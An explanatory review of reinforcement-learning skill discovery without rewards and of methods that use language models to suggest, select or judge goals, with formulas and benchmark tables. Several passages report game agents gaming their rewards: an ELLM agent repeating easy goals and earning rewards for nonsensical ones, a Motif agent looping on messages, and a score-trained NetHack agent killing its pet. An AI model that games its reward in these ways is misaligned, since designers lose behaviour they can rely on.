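# Using language models to specify or constrain the skills of unsupervised reinforcement learning agents

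## Learning skills without a reward, 2016–2023

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. Usually someone writes the scoring rule, or reward, for one task, such as walking forward or opening a drawer. In unsupervised reinforcement learning, the agent first practises without a set task, usually in a physics simulator, and learns a range of behaviours, or skills. Engineers then use these skills for tasks they had not specified in advance. This saves them time writing and tuning a reward for every behaviour, but gives them little control over which behaviours the agent learns. Since 2023, researchers have tried to regain some of that control by using language models and models that compare images with sentences. They built on a few methods from 2016 to 2023 that did not use language.

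### States, actions and rewards

At each time step, the agent observes a state s, which for a simulated robot may be a list of joint angles, speeds and coordinates, or a camera image. The agent chooses an action a, such as a set of forces on the joints, and the simulator returns the next state s'. The agent chooses actions using a policy, π(a|s), a neural network that gives the probability of each action in each state. After every step the agent receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over an episode of T steps. Most algorithms also discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more.

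A reward function defines a task, so the same agent learns something else if the function changes (Lintunen, 2025, *VendiRL*). An intrinsic reward comes from the training method itself, which might, for example, reward the agent for reaching states that its own model failed to predict.

Researchers fit many behaviours into one network by giving the policy a second input, a skill vector z. The training program draws this short list of random numbers at the start of each episode and holds it fixed until the episode ends. The policy becomes π(a|s, z), and a skill is the behaviour it produces for a particular z. Initially z doesn't correspond to any particular behaviour, and training with the intrinsic reward has to create that correspondence. For a downstream task, engineers usually freeze the policy and train a small controller to pick a new z every 10 or 100 steps.

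### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

Karol Gregor and colleagues set the pattern in 2016 with variational intrinsic control, which rewards an agent when the state at the end of an episode reveals which z it had received. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, extended the idea to every state along the way. Their method, DIAYN, maximises the mutual information between states and skills:

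I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the skill z before observing the agent, and H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains after observing one state. The difference is large when the state reveals the skill. DIAYN draws z from a fixed uniform distribution because variational intrinsic control, which also learned the distribution, soon sampled only a handful of skills. Another term rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible.

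Computing H(Z|S) exactly is out of reach, so DIAYN trains a second network, the discriminator q(z|s), to guess z from the state. The agent's reward at each step is

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing z in the first place. With 50 equally likely skills, a discriminator that guesses blindly yields a reward of 0, and one that is certain and correct yields log 50, about 3.9. No behaviour can earn more than that.

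A simulated half-cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a plane, learned to run forwards and backwards at several speeds, to flip and to fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk in curves, but not in a straight line. On several benchmarks, one of the learned skills solved the standard task without the agent ever receiving its reward.

The weakness of this reward is that it has a maximum. The agent has nothing more to gain once the discriminator can separate the skills, whether they end ten metres apart or differ by a few degrees in one knee. Rho, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Guided Skill Discovery* that neural networks easily detect minute numerical differences, so a few degrees are enough. Formally, I(S; Z) = I(f(S); Z) for any invertible function f, so shrinking every movement to a hundredth of its size leaves the mutual information unchanged.

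Eysenbach and colleagues recognised that skills could be distinguishable yet differ very little. They relied on the randomness term to prevent this, reasoning that skills which act at random must keep well apart to remain recognisable. But when Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, trained DIAYN on the ant with a continuous, two-dimensional z, it learned to pose in place. The ant in the original experiments did walk, so the details of the set-up evidently matter. Still, the objective gives posing and walking the same score, and posing is easier to learn.

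### Paying for distance

The remedy in that 2022 paper, Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery or LSD, comes out of a short piece of algebra. Let a learned function φ, the latent map, place each state at a point in a space with as many dimensions as z. Write Δ = φ(s_T) − φ(s_0) for the displacement on this map over a whole episode, and let Δ serve as the discriminator's guess at z. With a bell-shaped error distribution, variational intrinsic control then maximises −½‖z − Δ‖², apart from a constant, and this multiplies out to

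−½‖z − Δ‖² = Δᵀz − ½‖Δ‖² − ½‖z‖²

The agent's actions don't affect the last term. The product Δᵀz is large when the displacement is long and points along z, while the middle term penalises length. LSD keeps the product and drops the penalty.

On its own the product would be worthless, since φ could multiply all its outputs by a million and collect the reward while the agent stood still. A constraint prevents this:

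‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ d(x, y) for all states x and y

Distances on the map may not exceed distances in the world, as some chosen measure d reckons them. In LSD, d is ordinary straight-line distance between lists of state variables. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, wrote the method down for any d and named it distance-maximising skill discovery. It forces the agent to travel because

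Δᵀz ≤ ‖z‖ · ‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖z‖ · d(s_0, s_T)

Beyond a certain point, the agent can increase the left-hand side only by getting further from its starting point, and the incentive does not stop at a maximum like log 50.

A reward at every step is easier to learn from than one payment at the end, so the method splits the displacement into steps:

r = (φ(s') − φ(s))ᵀz

Without discounting, the sum of these rewards over an episode telescopes to (φ(s_T) − φ(s_0))ᵀz, because each intermediate φ(s_t) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For a given z, the total therefore depends only on the first and last states. An agent that loops back to its starting point receives a total reward of zero, however far it went.

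With discounting, a loop that returns to its starting point can still have a positive total reward. Suppose the agent receives 1 per step for 100 steps in direction z and −1 per step for 100 steps back. With γ = 0.99, the outward steps contribute about 63 and the steps back about −23, for a total of about 40. Continuing in direction z for all 200 steps would give about 87, so the straight path still scores higher, but by a smaller margin than without discounting.

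The constraint needs an enforcer, and in the general method this is a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, in effect a price on overstretching the map. Three updates alternate. The policy trains on the reward r. The map φ changes so as to maximise, on average over recorded steps,

(φ(s') − φ(s))ᵀz + λ · min(ε, d(s, s') − ‖φ(s) − φ(s')‖)

and λ changes so as to minimise the second part. When the map stretches a step further than d allows, the bracket turns negative, λ rises, and stretching costs φ more than it brings in. When there is room to spare, λ falls and the map can expand again. The small positive number ε limits the credit for staying inside the bound. The enforcement is approximate, with a single price covering every pair of states. LSD itself did without λ: it used spectral normalisation, which limits how steeply a network's output can change, and which suits straight-line distance only.

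### What counts as far

The skill vector is short, two numbers in many of the ant experiments, while the state may have dozens of variables or thousands of pixels, so the map has to leave out nearly everything. It uses its few dimensions for the changes that d lets it stretch the most, and these become the skills. In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) state that d determines the priority in which the agent learns behaviours. They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a linear version of their method is equivalent to principal component analysis, a statistical technique for finding the directions in which data vary most.

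Straight-line distance treats all state variables alike. An ant or a humanoid on an open floor can change its position more than anything else about its state, and LSD trained both to run far in almost every direction. When a robot arm is beside a movable object, the gripper's coordinates can change as much as the object's, and the gripper is easier to move, so the skills LSD learned moved the arm and left the object where it was. Straight-line distance also fails with camera images, because the numerical difference between two images is a poor measure of how far anything has moved.

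Controllability-aware Skill Discovery (CSD) measures the distance between states by how rare the transition between them is, instead of by straight-line distance. A model q(s'|s) learns which transitions the current skills produce, and the distance d(s, s') is −log q(s'|s), up to constants. As the agent masters a transition, it becomes more common and its distance shrinks, so the reward starts to favor harder transitions. In a simulated kitchen, the distance for sliding a cabinet door was large at around 4,000 episodes, then fell once the agent could do it. Lifting the kettle and opening the microwave came later. With 16 skills, CSD achieved 10 of 13 kitchen tasks on average in tests by Park, Lee and colleagues, compared with 4 for DIAYN and 2 for LSD.

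Rarity is not a proper distance, because it can differ between the two directions and a detour can come out shorter than the direct route. The same paper proves that this does no harm, since any non-negative d imposes exactly the same constraint on φ as some distance that has neither flaw and is nowhere larger than d. Researchers can therefore choose their own measure, which later allowed the use of measures built from language.

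METRA sets d to the smallest number of time steps needed to get from one state to the other. Successive states are one step apart, so it is enough to require ‖φ(s) − φ(s')‖ ≤ 1 for every step the agent takes; the bound on longer distances follows by adding steps together. Counting steps requires no coordinates, and METRA learned from 64-by-64-pixel images alone to move a simulated four-legged robot and a humanoid in many directions, which none of the earlier methods in the comparison managed. The number of steps between two states can depend on the direction of travel, as when falling off a ledge is quicker than climbing back. Distance under φ is the same in both directions, so it cannot exceed the smaller of the two counts.

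### Reward-free training in 2026

METRA is still the standard that new methods try to outperform. *COLLIE* (2026) singles out distance maximisation as an outstanding category of skill discovery, and *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses METRA and a close relative, Contrastive Successor Features (CSF), as its leading baselines. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) says CSF came from re-analysing METRA in terms of mutual information, so the distance-maximisation and mutual-information lines of work have partly merged again.

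The 2026 tests were hard on both. The researchers froze each skill policy, trained a controller to reach random goals, and recorded how often it succeeded, averaged over four training runs with the robot's joint and position data as input:

| Simulated body and start | CSF | METRA | New method (GenDa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, usual start | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Humanoid, random start | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
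| Quadruped, usual start | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Dog, usual start | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Fish, usual start | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

Park, Oh and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. Training reuses old recordings with their original z even though φ has since changed, so one z comes to stand for several behaviours. The policy also sees the robot's absolute position and ties its skills to it, so the skills fail when the starting position changes. GenDa relabels each recording with the direction that the current φ assigns to it, and it removes from the policy's input the information that φ already captures. It still has a bias common to the whole family of methods, because rewarding distance favours large movements over the small, precise ones that handling objects requires.

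*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards by how well an agent could learn to predict the world from the experience each one produced. Curiosity, which rewards surprise or uncertainty, did best overall, though no single reward was best everywhere. The family of rewards that includes DIAYN did badly when agents learned from camera images. The comparison tested skill discovery as a way to gather data, and only indirectly tested the skills themselves. Some skills have also been transferred from simulation to real robots. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (Rho, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used skill discovery to help a real four-legged robot learn to leap over a gap, and *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) also reports a successful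 transfer to hardware.

### What a designer could decide

None of these formulas includes a term for what the designer wants. Lintunen notes that users bring in prior knowledge when they choose the number of skills or the notion of diversity, but neither choice specifies a behaviour. Designers could aim for particular behaviour only by choosing which state variables the method received. Eysenbach and colleagues gave DIAYN's discriminator only the ant's centre of mass, so that skills had to differ in where the body went, and the ant did better on a navigation task. Others used only the horizontal coordinates of a walking robot, or only the position of the object next to a robot arm. Without this restriction, earlier methods mostly could not move the object, but CSD did about as well as the best of them did with it.

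Choosing which state variables the discriminator sees gives only crude control over the skills. The designer has to know which variables matter, and the variables have to exist as separate numbers, which they do not in a camera image. The skills also ignore whatever the designer leaves out. Park, Choi and colleagues observe that a method which sees only horizontal position neglects everything except locomotion. The main limitation is that a list of variables can make the robot's position vary but cannot keep it out of one corner or make it run without flipping. In principle the discriminator could take any function of the state, but a person would have to write that function, which is close to writing a reward. Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) complain in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* that a simulated cheetah learns to roll in all directions when given no further guidance.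 *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) refines the approach by having the designer split the state into groups of variables and pick METRA or DIAYN for each, with extra rewards for style.

Control is the degree to which a designer's advance instructions determine which skills the agent learns. Judging it requires measuring both compliance, the share of behaviour that follows the instructions (for instance, the percentage of episodes without a flip), and remaining diversity, how much the skills still vary. A robot that never moves complies perfectly with a ban on flipping but has learned nothing. METRA without guidance, by contrast, learns a wide variety of skills, and any compliance is by chance.

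For diversity most papers report state coverage. Park, Choi and colleagues, for example, counted the one-by-one squares of floor that the robot entered in 200 random trajectories. Such a count rewards travel and misses a backflip performed on the spot. Lintunen proposes the Vendi Score, a measure with roots in ecology. It starts from a table K of pairwise similarities between n skills and takes the eigenvalues λ_i of K/n:

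VS = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

Eight identical skills score 1, and eight completely dissimilar ones score 8. In Lintunen's example, eight untrained skills scored 2.6, and eight skills trained with mutual information scored 7.6. The score's usefulness depends on the similarity function, however. The function in this example measured overlap, so skills that lie side by side without touching would count as fully distinct, which is the same weakness DIAYN had.

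### Turning sentences into numbers

To steer this machinery with words, a program has to compare sentences numerically. A text embedding makes that possible. A neural network, trained on large amounts of text, turns any sentence into a list of numbers of fixed length, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = aᵀb / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which depends on the directions of the two lists and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), for example, have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

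A captioner is a program or model that turns a robot's state into a sentence. It can be a fixed rule that inserts coordinates into a template, which is how Rho, Li and colleagues present states to a language model, or a neural network that describes a picture. Later comparisons can't use any information the captioner leaves out. For example, if the sentence gives the robot's position but not its posture, an upright robot and an upside-down one in the same position get the same description.

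CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, removes the need to caption the state when the state is an image. Its image and text networks learned together from captioned pictures to map both images and text into one space, where a picture is close to the sentences that fit it. A designer can therefore use the cosine similarity between a camera frame and a sentence to score how well the robot's appearance matches the sentence, without knowing its joint angles.

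## Language models suggest goals to explore, from 2023

A program can use a captioner and a text embedding to check whether an agent has done what a sentence describes. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) introduces ELLM (Exploring with Large Language Models), which uses this check to reward an agent for doing any of the things a language model suggests. ELLM addresses a weakness of rewarding novelty alone. A household robot rewarded only for novelty can keep rearranging the furniture in new ways and never do anything useful.

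### From a suggestion to a reward

Du and colleagues tested ELLM mainly in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and must eat, drink and sleep. The game's achievements form a tree, in which making a pickaxe requires a crafting table and making a table requires wood. In the original game, a single "do" command attacks a zombie or eats a plant, depending on what the player is facing. Du and colleagues replaced this command with separate verb-noun combinations, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260 and let the agent attempt nonsensical ones, such as drinking a furnace.

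At each step, ELLM does the following:

1. A state captioner fills in a template with the kinds of object in view, the player's belongings and any health problems, such as hunger.
2. A language model (Codex, from OpenAI) receives this caption, a list of valid verbs, two worked examples and the question of what to do. It answers with a list of goals, g₁ to g_k.
3. The program deletes any goal that the agent has already achieved in the same episode.
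4. The agent acts, and a transition captioner describes the event in a phrase c. In Crafter this is just the name of the action, such as "chop tree".
5. The program embeds c and the goals with a network E and finds the best match, m = max over i of cos(E(c), E(g_i)).

The reward is

r = m if m > T, and r = 0 otherwise

where T is a threshold that the designer sets.

Suppose an agent is standing in front of a cow and the similarity threshold is 0.9. The similarities in this example are made up. The language model suggests "attack cow", "chop tree" and "eat plant". The agent attacks the cow, and the caption "attack cow" matches the three goals at 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4, so the reward is 1.0. If the agent attacks the cow again, the reward is 0, because the filter has removed the first goal and the best remaining match is 0.5. Attacking a zombie on the first step might have matched "attack cow" at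 0.75, which is also below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the agent would have been rewarded for attacking the zombie as if it were a cow.

The filter was essential because, without it, the agent learned to repeat a few easy goals. The similarity also has a drawback. In 2024, when researchers began to measure how far apart two states are when described in words, they pointed out that the similarity is not a valid distance.

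ELLM has no skill vector z. In one version, the policy receives an embedding of the current suggestions, which serves a similar purpose. In the other, the policy is not given the goals and must infer from the scene what will earn a reward. The two versions performed about equally well during this first stage of training.

### Good and bad suggestions in Crafter

ELLM unlocked about 6 achievements per episode, averaged over five training runs. An oracle, which suggested only sensible goals from the game's own list, unlocked 9. Methods that reward novelty unlocked fewer than 3. Among these, APT rewards states that differ from earlier ones, and RND rewards states that a network fails to predict. Another method rewarded every possible combination of verb and noun once per episode, whether or not it was sensible. It checked for success in the same way as the oracle, so the gap between its score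 and the oracle's measures how much an agent gains from knowing which goals are sensible, and ELLM closed roughly half of that gap.

Du and colleagues also sorted the goals that the language model suggested and those for which the agent earned a reward. They repeated the exercise with a second prompt, which had nine written rules but only two example goals instead of seven:

| Kind of goal | Suggested, first prompt | Rewarded, first prompt | Suggested, second prompt | Rewarded, second prompt |
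|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | 64.9% | 66.5% | 34.1% | 44.4% |
| Against common sense ("mine grass") | 16.4% | 32.4% | 20.5% | 54.8% |
| Wrong for the situation (a table without wood) | 13.6% | 1.1% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Impossible in the game ("place lava") | 5.0% | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |

Training filters out impossible goals, because the agent never achieves them, but not pointless ones. The program counts a goal as achieved when the agent performs the named action in front of the right object, so attacking a plant earns the same reward as drinking water. As a result, nearly a third of the rewarded goals went against common sense, twice the proportion among the suggested goals.

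With the second prompt, more than half of the rewarded goals went against common sense, yet the agent's performance in the game held up. An agent can unlock six achievements while often behaving nonsensically, so the number of achievements is a poor measure of how sensibly it behaves. A designer who cares about nonsensical behaviour has to count it separately.

The good suggestions were partly due to the prompt's examples. Of the ten sensible goals for which the agent earned rewards, six were examples in the first prompt. Whoever writes the examples therefore chooses some of the agent's behaviour, although the results with the second prompt suggest that the agent could manage with far fewer examples.

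### What happens when a goal is missing

Du and colleagues warn that if the language model never suggests a key skill, the agent can permanently fail to learn it. This is worse than a bad suggestion, which wastes some of the agent's time. Codex, for example, never suggested making a wooden pickaxe. In Crafter a player needs one to mine stone, and needs stone tools to get iron and then diamond, so many of the game's achievements depend on it. The agent could still make a pickaxe by accident, but it had no reason to do it again because it received no reward.

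Omissions are also harder to spot than errors. Anyone reading the suggestions would notice "make diamond", but it takes some knowledge of the game to notice that a pickaxe is missing.

Other parts of the method also leave out some behaviors. One downstream task was to plant two plants in a row, but the state captioner could not express a row. Another was to chop four trees one after the other, which the filter discourages because it rewards each goal only once per episode. ELLM was still the only method with some success on all the downstream tasks in Crafter. Retraining the old policy directly on these tasks worked badly, so Du and colleagues trained a new agent for each task and let the old policy choose half of the new agent's exploratory actions.

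The captions so far came straight from the game's internal data and were always correct. Du and colleagues also trained a captioner on 847 human descriptions and 900 synthetic ones, and lowered the threshold to 0.5 to allow for more varied wording. The captioner missed 11% of achievements on average, but every case of "chop grass", because people had described the result (collecting a sapling) rather than the action. False rewards were a bigger problem, and often arose between achievements that shared a word such as "wood" or "stone". An agent that chopped a tree would probably also receive the reward for chopping grass. ELLM's performance dropped with this captioner but remained fairly good.

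In a second simulator, Housekeep, a robot tidies a room by moving misplaced objects. Du and colleagues used four rooms with five misplaced objects each, and asked a language model whether each object belonged in each possible place. The model rejected at least 87% of the wrong placements in every room. It was worse at recognising correct placements, accepting 85.7% and 87.5% of them in the first two rooms but only 50% and 66.7% in the others. During pretraining, the agent did much better in the first two rooms, as one would expect if it gets no reward for correct placements that the model fails to recognise. Some of the model's errors were debatable. For example, it accepted a vase on the living-room table, which the crowdsourced reference answers did not allow.

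### Rewards from video

ELLM needs a caption for everything the agent does. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *LiFT*, did without these captions by letting a second model watch the agent. A language model, Vicuna-13B, receives a list of nearby objects and animals and the tool in the agent's hand, and proposes a task, such as milking a cow. MineCLIP, a relative of CLIP trained on YouTube videos of Minecraft, then compares the last few frames of the agent's view with the instruction:

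r = cos(V(recent frames), E(instruction))

Here V embeds the video and E embeds the sentence. The policy also receives the instruction, so a person can later select a behaviour by typing a new instruction.

This reward was noisy because it changed with whatever came into view. Nam and colleagues therefore averaged it over a short window, subtracted a fixed amount, and rewarded the agent only when the result exceeded its previous best in the episode. An agent that keeps standing and looking at a sheep then stops receiving rewards.

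The LiFT agent trained on 40 starting situations and was tested on eight tasks worded by humans, such as shearing a sheep or killing a zombie. It succeeded in 50% of attempts. The policy it started from, which had learned by imitating recordings of Minecraft players, succeeded in 19%, and two versions trained further to seek variety succeeded in 14% and 16%. Some of the difference comes from LiFT being told what to do, because the other three could not take instructions.

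Replacing the language model's proposals with tasks written by people left the result unchanged at 49%. This is limited support for the proposals, because the situations left little to guess. Nam and colleagues had placed a suitable animal or object nearby and often put the right tool in the agent's hand, and they prompted the model to prioritise both. When no animal came into view, the model's proposals included watering plants with a bucket, killing a plant and "observe", and in one case it proposed nothing.

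The reward was the weaker half of the system. Nam and colleagues show that MineCLIP gives high scores to behaviour loosely related to the task, and often doesn't give its highest score at the moment of success. In one of their examples, it mainly rewarded one part of the task, and the agent struggled to learn the rest. They suspect the cause is the training videos, in which a player may explain an action long after performing it. In shorter training runs, LiFT reached 42%, or 33% without the smoothing. It reached 0% when it started from a random policy instead of the one that imitated people, so the language and video models could steer an agent that already knew how to play but could not teach one from scratch. Researchers also began in 2023 to have language models compare descriptions of two situations and choose the preferable one.

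### Goals that the agent is ready to learn

A suggestion can be sensible and still be a poor use of training time, because the agent has already mastered the goal or is nowhere near ready for it. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, start from a fixed list of goals and use a language model to predict which of them the agent is currently getting better at. The priority of a goal g is its absolute learning progress:

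ALP(g) = |C_t(g) − C_{t−N}(g)|

C_t(g) is the predicted probability that the agent now achieves g, and C_{t−N}(g) is the prediction from a copy of the predictor saved N updates earlier. A goal whose predicted success has risen from 0.2 to 0.5 gets a priority of 0.3. A mastered goal that stays at 0.95 and an impossible goal that stays at 0 both get a priority of 0. A goal that falls from 0.9 to 0.6 also gets a priority of 0.3, so the agent returns to goals it is forgetting.

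The predictor is a language model with a small network on top, trained on the outcomes of recent episodes. Practising one goal also changes the predictions for goals the model represents similarly, so the agent doesn't have to try each of them.

Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a text game in which an agent grasps objects, grows plants with water and uses the plants to grow animals. Each goal pairs an instruction with a set of objects. Of 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, for example because there was no water, and only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore. An agent that picks goals at random therefore spends about four out of five episodes on impossible goals.

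After 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method to reach at least 90% success in every category without help from experts. A version that used ready-made groups of goals learned faster, but Gaven and colleagues had put all the impossible goals in a group of their own, so it started with much of the information MAGELLAN had to learn. MAGELLAN worked badly when they froze the language model and trained only the small network. Before training, the language model's representation of the goals showed no visible grouping by type or feasibility. The useful similarities between goals came from practice in the game, and general knowledge of language was not enough. The language model was small, with 248 million parameters, and Gaven and colleagues advise against extending the results to real-world settings.

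Learning progress determines the order in which the agent practises the goals on the list. It does not measure whether a goal is desirable, so a designer who uses MAGELLAN controls the agent mainly by choosing which goals to list.

*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) used MAGELLAN to pick goals and added a way to build hard goals out of easier ones. A language model breaks the current goal into subgoals, and a smaller network carries them out. At each decision, the language model chooses from a menu that includes each goal with a probability equal to the smaller network's estimated chance of achieving it, with a small minimum so that new goals are still tried occasionally. When the two models achieve a goal together, the smaller network trains on the whole sequence of actions until it can achieve the goal alone. The goal then becomes a skill that the language model can call on.

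In Crafter, with 17 goals and 250,000 steps of training, the comparison methods learned faster at first and then levelled off, while HERAKLES kept improving. Carta and colleagues also tried goals that the agents had never practised:

| Goal | HERAKLES | Language model without skills (POAD) |
|---|---|---|
| Collect wood (practised) | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Collect 4 woods (new) | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| Make wood pickaxe (practised) | 0.47 | 0.75 |
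| Make wood sword (new) | 0.40 | 0.00 |

A language model that chose every elementary action itself was better than HERAKLES at making the pickaxe but, unlike HERAKLES, could not transfer this skill to making a sword, which needs the same preparation. HERAKLES also learned to make the pickaxe that ELLM's language model had left out, although someone had put it on HERAKLES's list of goals. Carta and colleagues name this dependence on an outside list as a limitation.

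### Goals from a reusable program

Asking a language model for goals at every step is slow. Du and colleagues estimated that queries alone would take 27 hours in a run of five million steps, and they avoided this by storing and reusing answers. In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the language model writes a program that turns any description of the game into a few goals weighted by importance. The model revises the weights every two million steps. It also marks which actions fit each goal, and the agent's policy blocks the rest.

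This block, or mask, is absent at the start of training. It strengthens until 40% of the way through, when the agent can take only matching actions, then weakens until it disappears at 80%.

Their method, SGRL, trains on the game's own reward, so it isn't reward-free like ELLM's first stage. Qi and colleagues tested it in Craftax-Classic, a faster copy of Crafter, and reported the game's standard score:

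score = exp((1/N) Σ ln(1 + s_i)) − 1

where s_i is the success rate on achievement i in percent and N is the number of achievements. The logarithm favours rare achievements. Going from 0% to 9% on one of them multiplies 1 + s_i by ten, while going from 50% to 100% only about doubles it.

After five million steps, SGRL scored 33.8%. A rerun of ELLM with a newer language model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 28.4%, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no language model, scored 24.8%. Human experts score 50.5%. To save time and money, the rerun got new goals from the language model only every 200 steps, which may have lowered its score. SGRL processed about 1,850 game steps per second, ELLM about 90 and PPO about 13,500.

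Qi and colleagues also tried keeping the mask at full strength throughout. That agent did well early on but fell behind, and after ten million steps it scored 38.5%, compared with 43.9% for the normal version and 40.0% for one with no mask. Qi and colleagues attribute the lower score to relying too heavily on the language model.

### Correcting the model's mistakes

None of these systems uses the agent's experience to detect that the language model has left out a necessary step. *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added such a correction. Its language model uses the game's manual to list skills, with the conditions each requires and the effects it has. An agent trains on one skill at a time, and the language model then revises the list to match what happened in the first successful attempts.

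The first version of the list included 19 pieces of wood, 11 of stone and 3 of iron as requirements for mining a diamond, but the agent needed only 9, 5 and 1. Without corrections to the list, the agent's success rate at collecting a diamond in Craftax-Classic fell from 88% to 67%.

Omissions did more damage than these overestimates. To eat a plant it has grown, the agent must wait about 600 steps for it to ripen, and sleep, eat and drink in the meantime to stay alive. Neither the manual nor the language model's list included this. The agent succeeded in about 92% of attempts with corrections and in none without them. Zabounidis and colleagues also changed the game's recipes to contradict what the model had assumed. When an iron pickaxe required two pieces of iron instead of one, success at collecting a diamond dropped to 5.4%, and corrections brought it back to 86.1%.

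The corrections can permanently miss skills that are useful but not strictly necessary, because they depend on what successful attempts have in common. In the full version of Craftax, an agent can reach the dungeon without fighting, so the analysis never listed fighting as a requirement and the agent did not practise it. The agent entered the dungeon in 58% of attempts, compared with around 90% for several ordinary agents, which earned rewards for every achievement and learned to fight.

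An agent can learn from experience what a goal requires, but not whether a person would have chosen it. Methods like ELLM assume that language models have learned something about which goals people would choose from human writing. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, using a game in which players choose which of six potions to brew and work out the recipes by trial and error. They compared 175 people with five language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model played 50 times.

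People tried a range of potions and gradually learned the recipes, though their approaches differed. Most of the models repeated the same choice more often than people did, and GPT-5, Claude and Qwen3 32B also tended to choose easier potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 brewed more successfully than people while they could choose, but their success rate dropped sharply in a surprise test on all the potions because they had kept to recipes they had already learned. Several models tended to choose the first potion in the list. Gemini's choices were closest to people's, but its runs varied less than people did. Asking the models to reason step by step or to act as human participants helped little.

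The models in this game chose goals for themselves, not for a reinforcement learning agent, so the results may not carry over to suggesting goals in a game like Crafter. If they do, a designer who wants varied skills can't rely on the language model for variety and will need something like ELLM's filter.

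## Language models judge behaviour, 2023–2025

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that evaluating is often easier than generating, so a language model that chooses goals badly may still be able to tell good play from bad. In the paper's method, also called Motif, the language model compares descriptions of two moments in a game and picks the better one, but it doesn't suggest goals or take actions. A small network learns from half a million of these comparisons to score any moment on its own, and the agent trains on the scores.

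### From comparisons to a reward

The game was NetHack, in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. On 10% to 20% of screens NetHack displays a short message, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" Motif uses these messages as ready-made captions.

Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, did the comparing. The prompt asked it to recall what it knew about NetHack, analyse two messages and answer 1, 2 or "none". A network R then learned a score for every message, on the assumption that a message with a higher score wins more comparisons:

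P(m₁ ≻ m₂) = exp(R(m₁)) / (exp(R(m₁)) + exp(R(m₂)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts R to minimise a loss, averaged over all pairs:

- −log P(m₁ ≻ m₂) if the language model chose message 1
- −log P(m₂ ≻ m₁) if it chose message 2
- −½ [log P(m₁ ≻ m₂) + log P(m₂ ≻ m₁)] if it chose neither

Suppose R gives two messages scores of 2 and 0. The formula predicts that the language model will choose the first with a probability of 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the language model chose the first and 2.13 if it chose the second, so a wrong prediction moves the scores strongly towards each other. For a verdict of "none", the loss is smallest when the two scores are equal.

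The agent doesn't receive R directly. Its reward for a message m is

r(m) = R(m) / N(m)³ if R(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

where N(m) counts how often the message has appeared in the episode and ε is the median score. The second appearance of a message earns an eighth of what the first one did. Without this division the agent got stuck in endless loops. The language model favoured messages about armour and weapons, as an experienced player would, but the agent had no action for using them and kept seeking them out anyway.

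An agent trained only on Motif's reward reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. Klissarov and colleagues think this is because the language model's ratings reflect future benefits. It rates opening a door highly because doors lead to new rooms, so the agent gets its reward well before the benefit arrives. The agent trained on the score quickly went down the stairs to monsters it was too weak to fight, while Motif's agent survived longer and killed more monsters.

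The two agents also differed in how often they killed their pets. A NetHack player starts with a kitten or a small dog, and killing it earns points. The agent trained on the score killed its pet 99.4% of the time. Motif's agent did so 33.4% of the time, though its rate varied widely between runs. The prompt didn't mention pets, so the lower rate came from what the language model had already learned about how people play.

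### Asking for a different style of play

To test whether a designer could steer the agent, Klissarov and colleagues added a preference to the prompt, had the language model judge the same pairs again, and trained a new agent on the result. They compared each agent with one whose prompt stated no preference:

| Agent | Prompt asked for | Prompt ruled out | Change in what the prompt asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
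| Gold Collector | Gold | Fighting, going down | 106% more gold |
| Descender | Going down the dungeon | Fighting, collecting gold | 17% more descents |
| Monster Slayer | Combat | Collecting gold, going down | 150% more kills |

A sentence clearly changed the behaviour, though much less for the Descender than for the others. The ten messages that rose most in the Descender's ranking included "The door resists!" and a remark about the full moon, but none about stairs, perhaps because messages about stairs already ranked high.

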